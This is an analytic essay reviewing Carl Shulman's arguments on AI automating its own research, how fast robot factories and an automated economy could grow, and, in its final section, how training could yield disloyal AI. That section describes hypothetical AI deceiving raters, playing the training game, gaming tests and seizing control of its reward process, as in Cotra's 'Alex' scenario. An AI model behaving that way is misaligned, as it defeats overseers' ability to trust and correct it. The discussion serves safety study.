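Davidson and Houlden simulated AI progress after AI takes over all AI research, with compute held constant. They concluded that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past. It might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. They assume that software supplied about half of recent progress, so making three years of progress in one year would require six years' worth of software improvements. They say nobody should trust the exact numbers.

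### How much research AI already does

Shulman proposed watching for when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 percent. By late 2026, several relevant measurements were available, nearly all from the companies that sell the AI.

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic had divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. This is a much better measure than counting lines of code because it covers the whole job. But Tadepalli points out that Anthropic published only the totals, without the task list or the individual ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot check the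 figure. Anthropic also acknowledges in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its models made the ratings, so the graders came from the same family as the system they graded.

If the 26 percent figure is right, Davidson's formulas for partial automation give a speed-up of between 1.35 and 2.5 times, a range that includes Shulman's threshold of 1.5 to 2 times. However, the formulas assume that AI needs no help with the automated part, and supervising it takes time.

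OpenAI said in September 2026 that its systems regularly complete research tasks that would take its staff days, and called this an automated research intern. OpenAI defines such an intern as doing well-specified tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute used by AI to write code internally had risen 100-fold in six months. This rise shows that managers find AI labour useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

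Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic survey in which staff estimated a fourfold gain. Both rely on people judging their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Self-reports have misled before. When METR researchers measured experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, AI appeared to make them slower, contrary to the programmers' own estimates. Anthropic engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and 董静, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026. Code takes little effort to produce when an AI writes it, so these counts probably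 rise much faster than useful research does.

There is less evidence on research judgement, which Patel cared about most. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its staff with those of its AI, Claude. Claude models released in 2025 did as well as the staff, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic also designed and scored this comparison itself. System cards, the technical reports that labs issue with new models, describe AI beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but often failing at complicated debugging. AI also seems to produce promising proposals more easily than finished results. In a large study by Si and colleagues (2025), experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Trehan and Chopra (2026) let AI attempt four research projects by itself and found weaknesses in both its taste and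 its execution.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI now does real work on the next generation of AI, so the feedback loop has started in the ordinary sense. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would still speed up if hiring stopped and the number of chips stayed fixed. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from full automation, since progress at a fully automated lab could still slow if improvements became hard enough to find.

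Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must double the research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

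To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period and used Anthropic's fourfold claim for the end. The gain per point is then

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9 percent, well below the threshold. If the true productivity gain was only twofold, it falls to 4.4 percent. To reach 15 percent a point, AI would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive. The comparison also flatters AI, because researchers' labour is only part of what goes into a discovery.

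The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Ho that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Faster recent growth in research spending would raise the threshold again. The disputed growth rate of software efficiency also mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations, and labs could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much compute they use to train their models.

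An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Each improvement in AI probably helps researchers more than the last, at least while AI is taking over new parts of the job. Hardly any researcher's work changed when GPT-2 replaced GPT-1, but GPT-5 was far more useful in a laboratory than GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

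A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. On their figures with the fourfold claim, each improvement in efficiency supplies a little over half of the research needed for the next improvement of the same size. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual pace, software progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and an eight-month doubling time would fall to three and a half months. With the more cautious twofold gain, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. In both cases progress would slow once staff and chips stopped growing. A lab could therefore see Shulman's drop from eight months to four without being in a self-sustaining explosion.

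Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways a real acceleration might fade. AI may first improve the parts of training where success is easy to measure, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves half of the speed the hardware allows, it can only become twice as fast, and further progress then depends on parts that AI cannot yet improve. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. They think a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a better way to learn and so remove the restriction.

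Two weeks after their paper, 22 researchers published a more urgent one. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The main claim in *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) is that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and that governments should act. GovAI's summary explains that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to 董静, the warning is based on studies of three areas of AI research, which put r at about 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

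These values of r match the central estimates for image recognition and language models in the table above, and are higher than those for chess and those from Tadepalli. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that the 22 researchers acknowledge that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion. They signed in a personal capacity, but some of them help run the companies whose unaudited figures the paper uses.

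The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, when AI does perhaps a quarter of the work at one company, while Hinton and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all the work. The feedback could be weak today and become strong later, as Shulman's concession about end-loaded gains would suggest. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. A METR survey in August 2025 had asked a different question, whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave that a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave it 8 percent.

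Shulman's argument also didn't depend on a fixed number of chips, because he expected revenue from AI to pay for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their fullest model. Revenue from a successful AI pays for chips and data, which are used to produce better AI, so progress can accelerate even if the software loop alone would fade. But this route is slower than the software loop, because people have to build the data centres and the factories that supply them. It also depends on local consent. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

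## From software to factories: how fast robots could multiply

In Shulman's account, AI eventually runs out of easy improvements to its own software. Companies then have an enormous supply of skilled labour that exists only on servers. Shulman told Patel that many people who imagine an intelligence explosion don't see how very capable programs would change industry or military power. He expected AI to start with what it could use soonest, running existing machines and directing human workers. It would then convert car factories to make robots, and use those robots to build more robots and factories.

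### Existing machines and human hands

Many cars and industrial robots already take instructions from a computer. Shulman thought AI could soon operate them well by practising in simulation and collecting any missing data from many machines running at once. He saw no deep obstacle, since people learn to drive with very little practice.

But there were few robots to run. Manufacturers made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and hands were among the scarcest and most expensive parts. Shulman thought hands were expensive partly because companies made few of them, since they had no software good enough to control them.

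Shulman said that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it moving their hands. AI could take over the looking and deciding, while people, who have billions of hands, did the manual work. A worker would wear a smartphone on a headset so that the AI could see the job through the camera and explain each movement. Someone with no training could then do work that normally takes years to learn.

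Shulman roughly estimated that if physical movement makes up 10 percent of the work in a rich country, moving everyone else into physical jobs could increase the supply of physical labor tenfold. He also estimated that coaching might raise typical productivity five or ten times, since average income worldwide was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned over $100,000.

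Shulman acknowledged that the second figure ignores the time needed to build tools for these workers. This is a large omission, since a machinist in Germany earns more than one in a poor country partly because of the factory, the power supply and the roads, and a headset provides none of them. The 10 percent was also an assumption. AI-directed labour would therefore probably need years of investment to reach a tenfold gain. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the same tenfold increase in physical output "within a few years". Like Davidson's earlier model, their forecast is only weak independent support for Shulman.

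### Turning car factories into robot factories

The robot industry had revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year, while the car industry made over 60 million cars and took in more than $2 trillion. Shulman proposed converting the car factories. By mass, he said, they could turn out a billion human-sized robots a year. He gave no weight for a car, but 1.5 tonnes is typical, and the arithmetic then works:

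60 million cars × 1,500 kg = 90 billion kg, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots.

A billion robots working around the clock would work as many hours as about four billion people, so Shulman thought that within about a year robots could produce more than human physical labor does.

Mass is a poor guide to how hard something is to make, though. Cars sell for about $22 per kilogram ($2 trillion divided by 90 billion kg). The better industrial robots cost about $50,000, and one that weighed 90 kg would cost $560 per kilogram, 25 times as much. Shulman said only that cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots. The gap is smaller for many industrial arms, which weigh several times as much as a person. But even a 90 kg humanoid selling for $20,000 would cost ten times as much per kilogram as a car.

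Much of the difficulty is in the parts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many humanoids the world could make if every existing supplier sold only to robot makers:

| Part | Humanoids a year from current world output | Growth needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1,000-fold |
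| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 800-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 220-fold |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs one at each major joint. The estimates are for a fairly simple robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If most manufacturers copied this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

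Batteries are less of a problem. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, enough to give a billion robots 2 kilowatt-hours each if none went to cars. A robot drawing about one kilowatt could then work for two hours before recharging.

The number of chips needed is much harder to estimate. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), studied the growth of an automated economy in a four-part series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, while a server with eight graphics chips performs 30 times that. One chip could then control almost four robots, and a billion robots would need about 270 million chips. Factories made tens of millions of chips in 2023. But plausible estimates of the brain's computation span four orders of magnitude, so the supply of chips might be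 the tightest limit of all or might hardly matter.

Estimating by floor space gives a much lower output than estimating by mass. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. On that basis, converting every car factory would produce about 54 million robots a year instead of a billion. The estimate relies on one American factory that has a target of 10,000 robots a year and currently makes 150 to 500, so it could easily be too high or too low. But assembly time depends more on the number of parts than on their weight, so floor space seems the better measure. The lower figure would delay Shulman's timetable but not stop it, since going from 54 million to a billion takes a little over four doublings.

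Shulman based his case for a quick conversion on the Second World War, when American manufacturers switched from civilian to military goods without AI. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the shift and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Annual growth in tank output rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold. At the wartime rates, plane production doubled in eight months and tank production in under six. More recently, Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones.

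These cases support Shulman's view of how fast production of one product can grow when money is no obstacle. They are weaker evidence about industry as a whole. Aircraft makers could take steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy, but if every industry has to double, there is nowhere else to take them from. Even with unlimited government money, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

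### From payback time to doubling time

Shulman began with money, as he had when he priced a chip that could replace an engineer. A factory worker who earns $50,000 for about 2,000 hours a year costs $25 an hour. A robot that does the same job for all 8,760 hours in a year produces

8,760 × $25 = $219,000.

At a price of $50,000, it pays for itself in under three months.

Shulman wanted to know how long a complete set of robots, computers, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another. A payback time measured in wages does not show this, because wages for physical work would fall once robots were plentiful, and buying another robot requires a factory that can make it. He warned Patel that the financial and physical returns would diverge.

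Doubling all of industry in a year makes factories much more expensive per unit of output. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year. Spreading that cost over ten years adds $1,000 to the price of each robot, while recovering it in the first year adds $10,000. Shulman therefore raised the capital cost tenfold.

That is slightly too pessimistic, because the factory keeps working after the first year. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a more exact rule, in which the cost per robot is

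factory cost × growth rate ÷ robots made per year.

Doubling every year means a continuous growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69, so the factory adds about $6,900 to the cost of each robot, a sevenfold increase.

Shulman expected savings to offset this increase. AI would eliminate the wages of engineers and managers, larger factories would be more efficient, and AI would improve the designs. He thought these changes could cut costs tenfold or more, bringing a $50,000 robot down to $5,000. Even if all $5,000 were factory cost and that cost rose tenfold, the robot would cost $50,000 again and still do work worth several times that in its first year. He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first, and later every few months.

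| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| A good industrial robot costs about $50,000 | Market data |
| A factory worker earns about $50,000 a year | Market data, rounded |
| A robot works as well as a good worker, without breaks | Assumption about future AI and hardware |
| Its work is worth about $219,000 a year | Calculation from present wages |
| Factory cost per robot rises tenfold | Calculation, for a ten-year factory and yearly doubling |
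| Other changes cut costs at least tenfold | Assumption |
| Industry doubles in under a year, then in months | Conclusion from all of the above |

The tenfold saving has the least evidence behind it, but a smaller one would still allow yearly doubling. If costs fell only threefold, a robot would cost about $167,000, the value of nine months of its work. With no savings, it would cost $500,000, more than two years of work, and yearly doubling would be out of reach. A deeper weakness is that the value of a robot's work is based on human wages, which depend on the machines and materials workers already have. Estimating how quickly those could multiply too requires tracing what each industry buys from the others.

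### What organisms can show

Living things reproduce far faster than any factory. Shulman mentioned bacteria that divide every 20 to 60 minutes when they have plenty of food, but making that food is a big part of the work, and these bacteria don't have to do it. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to make their own food, and by his figures the fastest can double in a day. Fruit flies have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. If a pair leaves 200 young every three weeks, the population grows 100-fold each generation, which is a doubling about every three days. Shulman said that after a year of this, "you just fill up anything accessible".

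Fruit flies show that no law of physics prevents a complicated system, even one with a brain, from copying itself within days. But a brain grows with partly random connections and has no port for loading files, so Shulman doubted that computers grown like brains would be worth much unless somebody found a way to copy existing AIs into them.

Organisms are an even weaker guide to how fast power stations could multiply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. Shulman also discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of molecular machines that reproduce like cells and work like factories. He bet that technology could eventually outdo biology in important ways. But chemists dispute whether such machines are possible, so he preferred an argument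 that doesn't need them.

Doubling eventually runs into a limit. Shulman said that humanity uses less than a thousandth of what he called Earth's heat envelope, which Patel took to mean the energy the planet receives from the sun. Ten doublings would multiply energy use by 1,024. They would take ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at one every six months.

Binder's figures imply a similar limit. He puts present power use at 18 terawatts and estimates that solar panels covering all land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. That is 333 times as much, or a little over eight doublings. Known copper reserves would run out sooner, at about 60 times present power, unless miners found more or engineers used less. So the rapid explosion Shulman described would not last long, at least on Earth.

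### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

The world economy last doubled in 19 years, but Davidson and Hadshar argue that fully automated factories could reproduce about once a year using current physical technology. Binder tested this with the tables in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters need electricity, ore and machinery, for example, and the industries that supply those need other things in turn. The calculation uses an identity:

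output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption.

An imaginary economy produces $100 of goods a year with equipment worth $70. If it uses up $50 of materials and replaces $10 of equipment, and nobody consumes anything, $40 remains for new equipment. The equipment grows at a rate of 40/70, or 0.57 a year, so it doubles about every 15 months. Binder solved the same problem for 398 American industries at once, looking for the mix that could grow fastest.

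He assumed full automation and no other new technology. His estimates depend on how hard the economy uses its equipment, so he calculated them for present use, for the round-the-clock shifts of a wartime emergency, and for a theoretical maximum with no downtime at all. Converted into doubling times, they are:

| Effects included so far | Present use | Emergency shifts | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
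| Labour costs nothing | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| + cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| + time for construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| + consumption by people | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots make little difference to the results because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes that a $30,000 humanoid replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present use rises from 15 months to just over two years.

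These figures are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The American economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculated the fastest way to shift from the American mix to the best one without lowering present living standards. He found that output of machinery and metals would double within months. Energy, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would take 4.3 years to double at present rates of plant use and 2.4 years with emergency shifts. Adding half a year for construction and reinvesting half of all output raised the emergency figure to 4.3 years, with the second doubling taking another 2.3 years.

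Shulman's forecast of a first doubling in less than a year looks reasonable for robots and machine tools, which start from a small base, but much too fast for the whole industrial system. This is the most important correction to his timetable. In Binder's model, there are about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, while Shulman imagined converted car factories making a billion a year almost immediately. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save only a few months, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

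Binder thinks yearly doubling is conservative. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows the robot economy to do without offices and to replace durable machines with cheap ones that wear out quickly. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of industry for nearly all its life. He also allows each industry to use older American methods, some from 1947, which needed more workers but less equipment. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. That is close to Shulman's estimate for later doublings, though Binder is unsure how far engineers could reduce the equipment needed.

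Binder thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for starting the project, so his work still has an institutional link to Shulman's. But the input-output tables come from government surveys unrelated to AI, and other researchers can repeat the calculation, so it provides stronger support than another estimate from the same circle would. An EA Forum contributor who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

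Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, did estimate the likelihood. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by 30 percent, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Part of their case comes from the growth models behind the returns to research, r. For the economy as a whole, r is only about 0.32, far lower than for chips or software. But if AI can replace workers, investment can increase labour along with machines. Growth then accelerates if

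r + β > 1,

where β measures how much output rises when both labour and machines increase. Doubling them should roughly double output, which would make β equal to 1, and anything above 0.68 is enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu also tried a model of an economy that produces no new ideas. If the chips and electricity for an AI worker cost about $15,000, an economy that saves 20 percent of its income can grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the AI needs ten times as much computing, such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The model leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu thank Shulman for comments and Open Philanthropy for funding.

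### Mines, power stations and building sites

Binder finds that mining is a minor limit on growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment to extract, and iron one and a half times as much, the growth rate would fall by about 0.02 a year.

Energy matters more. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, and nuclear power would lengthen it to 17. Readers of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, and has since written that the doubling time for such an economy could be closer to two years.

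Better solar technology could remove much of this limit. In the fourth part of the series, Binder describes thin panels built to last only a year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, they would return the energy used to make them in about ten days. Such a system could double in weeks, even with the factories included. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling times. But Binder's design needs materials that nobody yet manufactures at scale, and he worked it out with the help of an AI model. He also thinks robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might be harder to speed up than energy.

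Construction time becomes a bigger problem as growth gets faster. If equipment could reproduce at a rate a with no delay, and new equipment takes T years to start working, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT).

With equipment productivity, *a*, set at 1, a six-month construction delay lengthens the doubling time from 8 months to 12. Doubling the equipment's productivity would cut the doubling time to 4 months without the delay, but only to 7 months with it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as current best practice, and most factories take one to two years. For his fastest estimates, he assumes that permits take no time and robot crews work day and night.

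Several readers expected the worst shortage to be in advanced chips. Semiconductor factories take a long time to build, and the machines that print the most advanced circuits are hard to produce in larger numbers. Binder replied that chips make up too small a part of the equipment to hold everything back, though he had not studied them in detail. Shulman's plan depends more on chips than Binder's does, because a shortage would slow both robot production and the AI research that is supposed to improve the robots.

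### Work that stays human

Full automation may never arrive. The tasks left to people, which economists sometimes call weak links, could then hold back the whole economy, as they could AI research. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which machines do almost all the work but growth stays limited. As machine-made goods become cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever remains scarce, so overall growth comes to depend on how fast the supply of those scarce things grows.

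The size of the effect depends on how many tasks remain and on how badly production needs them. If people still do a share f of all tasks, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where ρ, as in the formula for research output, is lower when inputs are poorer substitutes. With f at 10 percent and ρ at −1, output rises 100-fold. In the extreme case, where production needs every task in fixed proportions, it rises tenfold. A 100-fold increase would keep growth above 30 percent a year if it happened within about 17 years, and a tenfold increase would have to happen within nine.

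Weak links therefore limit the economy's size until the next task is automated, but it could double several times very quickly before reaching that limit. Binder makes the same point in a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). If people must still handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. He expects AI to have learned the last task by then. But the freed workers may lack the skills for that task, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good estimate of f.

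Binder and his critics are also partly measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity. An economy could produce a thousand times as much steel while its measured income grew far more slowly, if most spending moved to services such as childcare and live music. Shulman's argument depends only on physical output, because that is what it takes to build robots and weapons.

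One reader asked Binder who would buy a new car every other day, arguing that if people stay in control, industry should grow only as fast as they want more things. Another reader replied that governments and companies could want factories to compete with their rivals, and that an arms race has no natural limit. If so, the fastest scenarios depend more on competition between powerful groups than on consumers. When Binder assumes that people reinvest only half of all output, the doubling time is still 20 months.

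Governments could also forbid much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from allowing it would be so large. They note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, yet people smuggled both out until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners, while rules on robots would restrict a country's own companies, as many countries have successfully done with nuclear power.

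Binder answers that a country that refused would fall behind one that didn't. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much, including weapons and robot soldiers. That is a strong reason to expect some government to allow it, but a weaker reason to expect this to happen quickly, since officials may not believe in the growth until a rival has shown it.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

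Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, still within the hundreds of thousands that Shulman quoted. Output of arms was doubling only every eight years. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months but was still only about 16,000. Even at that pace, going from 16,000 to a billion would take 16 doublings, or eight years.

Prices have moved the way Shulman expected. In 2023 he mentioned Elon Musk's promise of a humanoid robot for tens of thousands of dollars and warned that it might take much longer than Musk said. By August 2026 the Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell the full-sized Optimus for $20,000.

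Robots' abilities are further behind. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Engineers train them partly on recordings of people operating them by remote control. But Denain and Rivière report that most humanoids cannot do much useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. The rapid growth in sales is therefore poor evidence that robots are about to replace factory workers.

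Binder argues that robots lack intelligence rather than hardware. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Both examples support Shulman's view that better control software would make existing robot hands far more useful. But the people in these examples have a lifetime of experience in handling objects, so the examples don't show how soon AI will match their skill.

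Denain and Rivière also asked what would happen if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They thought the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require unusually good luck, above all in expanding the supply of reducers. These forecasts assume that people run the expansion and that robots do not yet help to build robots. Shulman expected AI to change both conditions.

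## How training could produce disloyal AI, and how people might detect it

Once AI directs research and robot factories, people have to rely on its motives as well as its skill. But developers train AI on its behaviour, and Shulman worried that very different motives can produce the same behaviour while people are in charge.

Shulman described three motives that could lead an AI to perform well in training without being loyal to people. It might want high ratings for their own sake. It might want its own tendencies to survive training, much as genes that promote reproduction spread. Or it might want to change something in the outside world, and behave well because gradient descent would otherwise alter that goal. An AI with this third motive could behave well even if it expected to be deleted and replaced, as companies constantly do with their systems, because a later system with the same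 goal would serve its purpose just as well.

### King Lear and the training game

Shulman illustrated the problem with a comparison from Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Shakespeare's King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he can't take it back. He could learn little about their loyalty from their kindness while he ruled, because an heir who only wanted the land had every reason to be kind.

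Cold Takes also describes how Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators can measure a car on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to overthrow the government.

Shulman referred Patel to his Open Philanthropy colleague Ajeya Cotra for a fuller account of how such motives might arise. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra imagines a company that trains one powerful model, called Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. Alex learns that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and what its raters like and overlook. Cotra calls this situational awareness. Alex can then earn the most reward by appearing as safe and helpful as possible while deceiving its raters whenever that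 would improve its rating, a strategy she calls *playing the training game*.

In the laboratory, the strategy does little harm. Alex tells white lies and works hardest on whatever people can measure. Later, many copies of Alex work in the outside world, doing research that people can barely follow. At some point they could take control of the reward process, either because this would earn them more reward than pleasing people or to protect some other goal. If people stop and penalise an early attempt, Cotra expects the training to make Alex more patient rather than more loyal.

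Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this training method was enough to produce them, and companies took only basic safety precautions. She didn't claim that the first and third assumptions were true, and mainly wanted to show what would happen without further precautions. Her essay, which reports no experiments, gives good reason to think that training can reward deception, but that alone doesn't show that a network would learn the strategy that earns the most reward.

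### When raters reward the wrong answer

An AI's incentive to deceive comes partly from honest mistakes by the people who rate its answers. Shulman's example was the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, but many people insist that the chance is one half. If a rater believes this, an AI gets a better rating for agreeing than for giving the right answer. The same can happen when raters don't want to hear the truth about their religion or politics.

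Suppose raters are wrong about 2 percent of questions, and an AI knows both the truth and what the raters believe. It would get a good rating 98 percent of the time if it always told the truth, and every time if it always said what the raters believe. The two strategies give the same answers to 98 percent of questions, so only the other 2 percent of the training data can distinguish them, and there the AI is rewarded for saying what the raters believe. Shulman said training would then actively remove the motive to always be honest and leave the motive to be honest when people would catch a lie.

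Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the sun, it would have received more reward by hiding the discovery. She thinks it would be surprising if today's developers had no such blind spots.

Shulman suggested improving the ratings and adding situations in which even a complicated deception gets caught, including traps where lying looks safe. An AI that lied compulsively would soon lose the habit. But he conceded that an AI that lied only when it was extremely confident of getting away with it would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one. He also recalled Hinton's recent remark that there was no known solution.

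### Why training might still produce decent motives

Shulman found grounds for hope in human motivation. The brain's reward system reinforces things like eating and avoiding injury. In principle, a mind could get the most reward by tampering with its reward signals so that they always indicated success, which researchers call wireheading. Some people find the idea attractive, but many would refuse a perfect drug, or the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a pleasant imaginary life. Parents want their children to be safe, not just to believe that they are. Caring about the real child helped parents avoid painful outcomes in the past, and they never experienced wireheading enough to learn to prefer it.

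An AI might likewise learn honesty from many cases where honesty was rewarded, and stay honest when it first had the chance to lie, hack its servers and set its own score. This would be a failure by the training procedure's standard, because the AI would miss the highest possible score. Shulman argued that an AI's motives depend on the training it has actually had, not on what infinite training would eventually produce.

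This argument can support worry as easily as hope, because if motives can depart from what training rewards, the departures can be bad as well as good. Evolution selected people for having children, for example, but people invented condoms to avoid having them. Shulman therefore wanted experiments in which developers vary the kind and amount of feedback, add cases that tempt the AI to lie, and see which motives develop.

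He also thought a false motive would be hard to maintain. He asked Patel to imagine that his podcast was secretly meant to spread disinformation for a foreign government, while observers watched him every second and his brain changed whenever they noticed something suspicious. An honest person only has to remember what happened, but Patel would have to invent a consistent false account of his thoughts. Shulman thought our ancestors had faced the same difficulty as they evolved, and that the easiest way for them to keep appearing trustworthy was to become somewhat trustworthy.

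Some people do keep up a deception for years, though. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean. Investigators did not establish that he had used banned drugs until more than five years after his last win. His case doesn't refute Shulman, because drug tests didn't change Armstrong's brain the way training changes an AI, but it shows how long people can hide cheating when the tests are predictable.

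The result also doesn't have to be perfect. By Shulman's account, even the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought humanity would have a good chance if it started with digital copies of human brains, although people are unreliable. Shulman's target was an AI like a sober, ethical person committed to not seizing power. Such AIs could then help improve their successors in small steps, while unmodified versions checked the effect of each change.

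However, ordinary human decency may be too low a standard for an AI. In part 2, Shulman told Patel that individuals rarely seize power partly because everyone else outnumbers them, and a criminal can't use the proceeds of a crime to become a million people. An AI might be able to do that, so it would need to resist a temptation that hardly any decent person has faced.

### What random checks can catch

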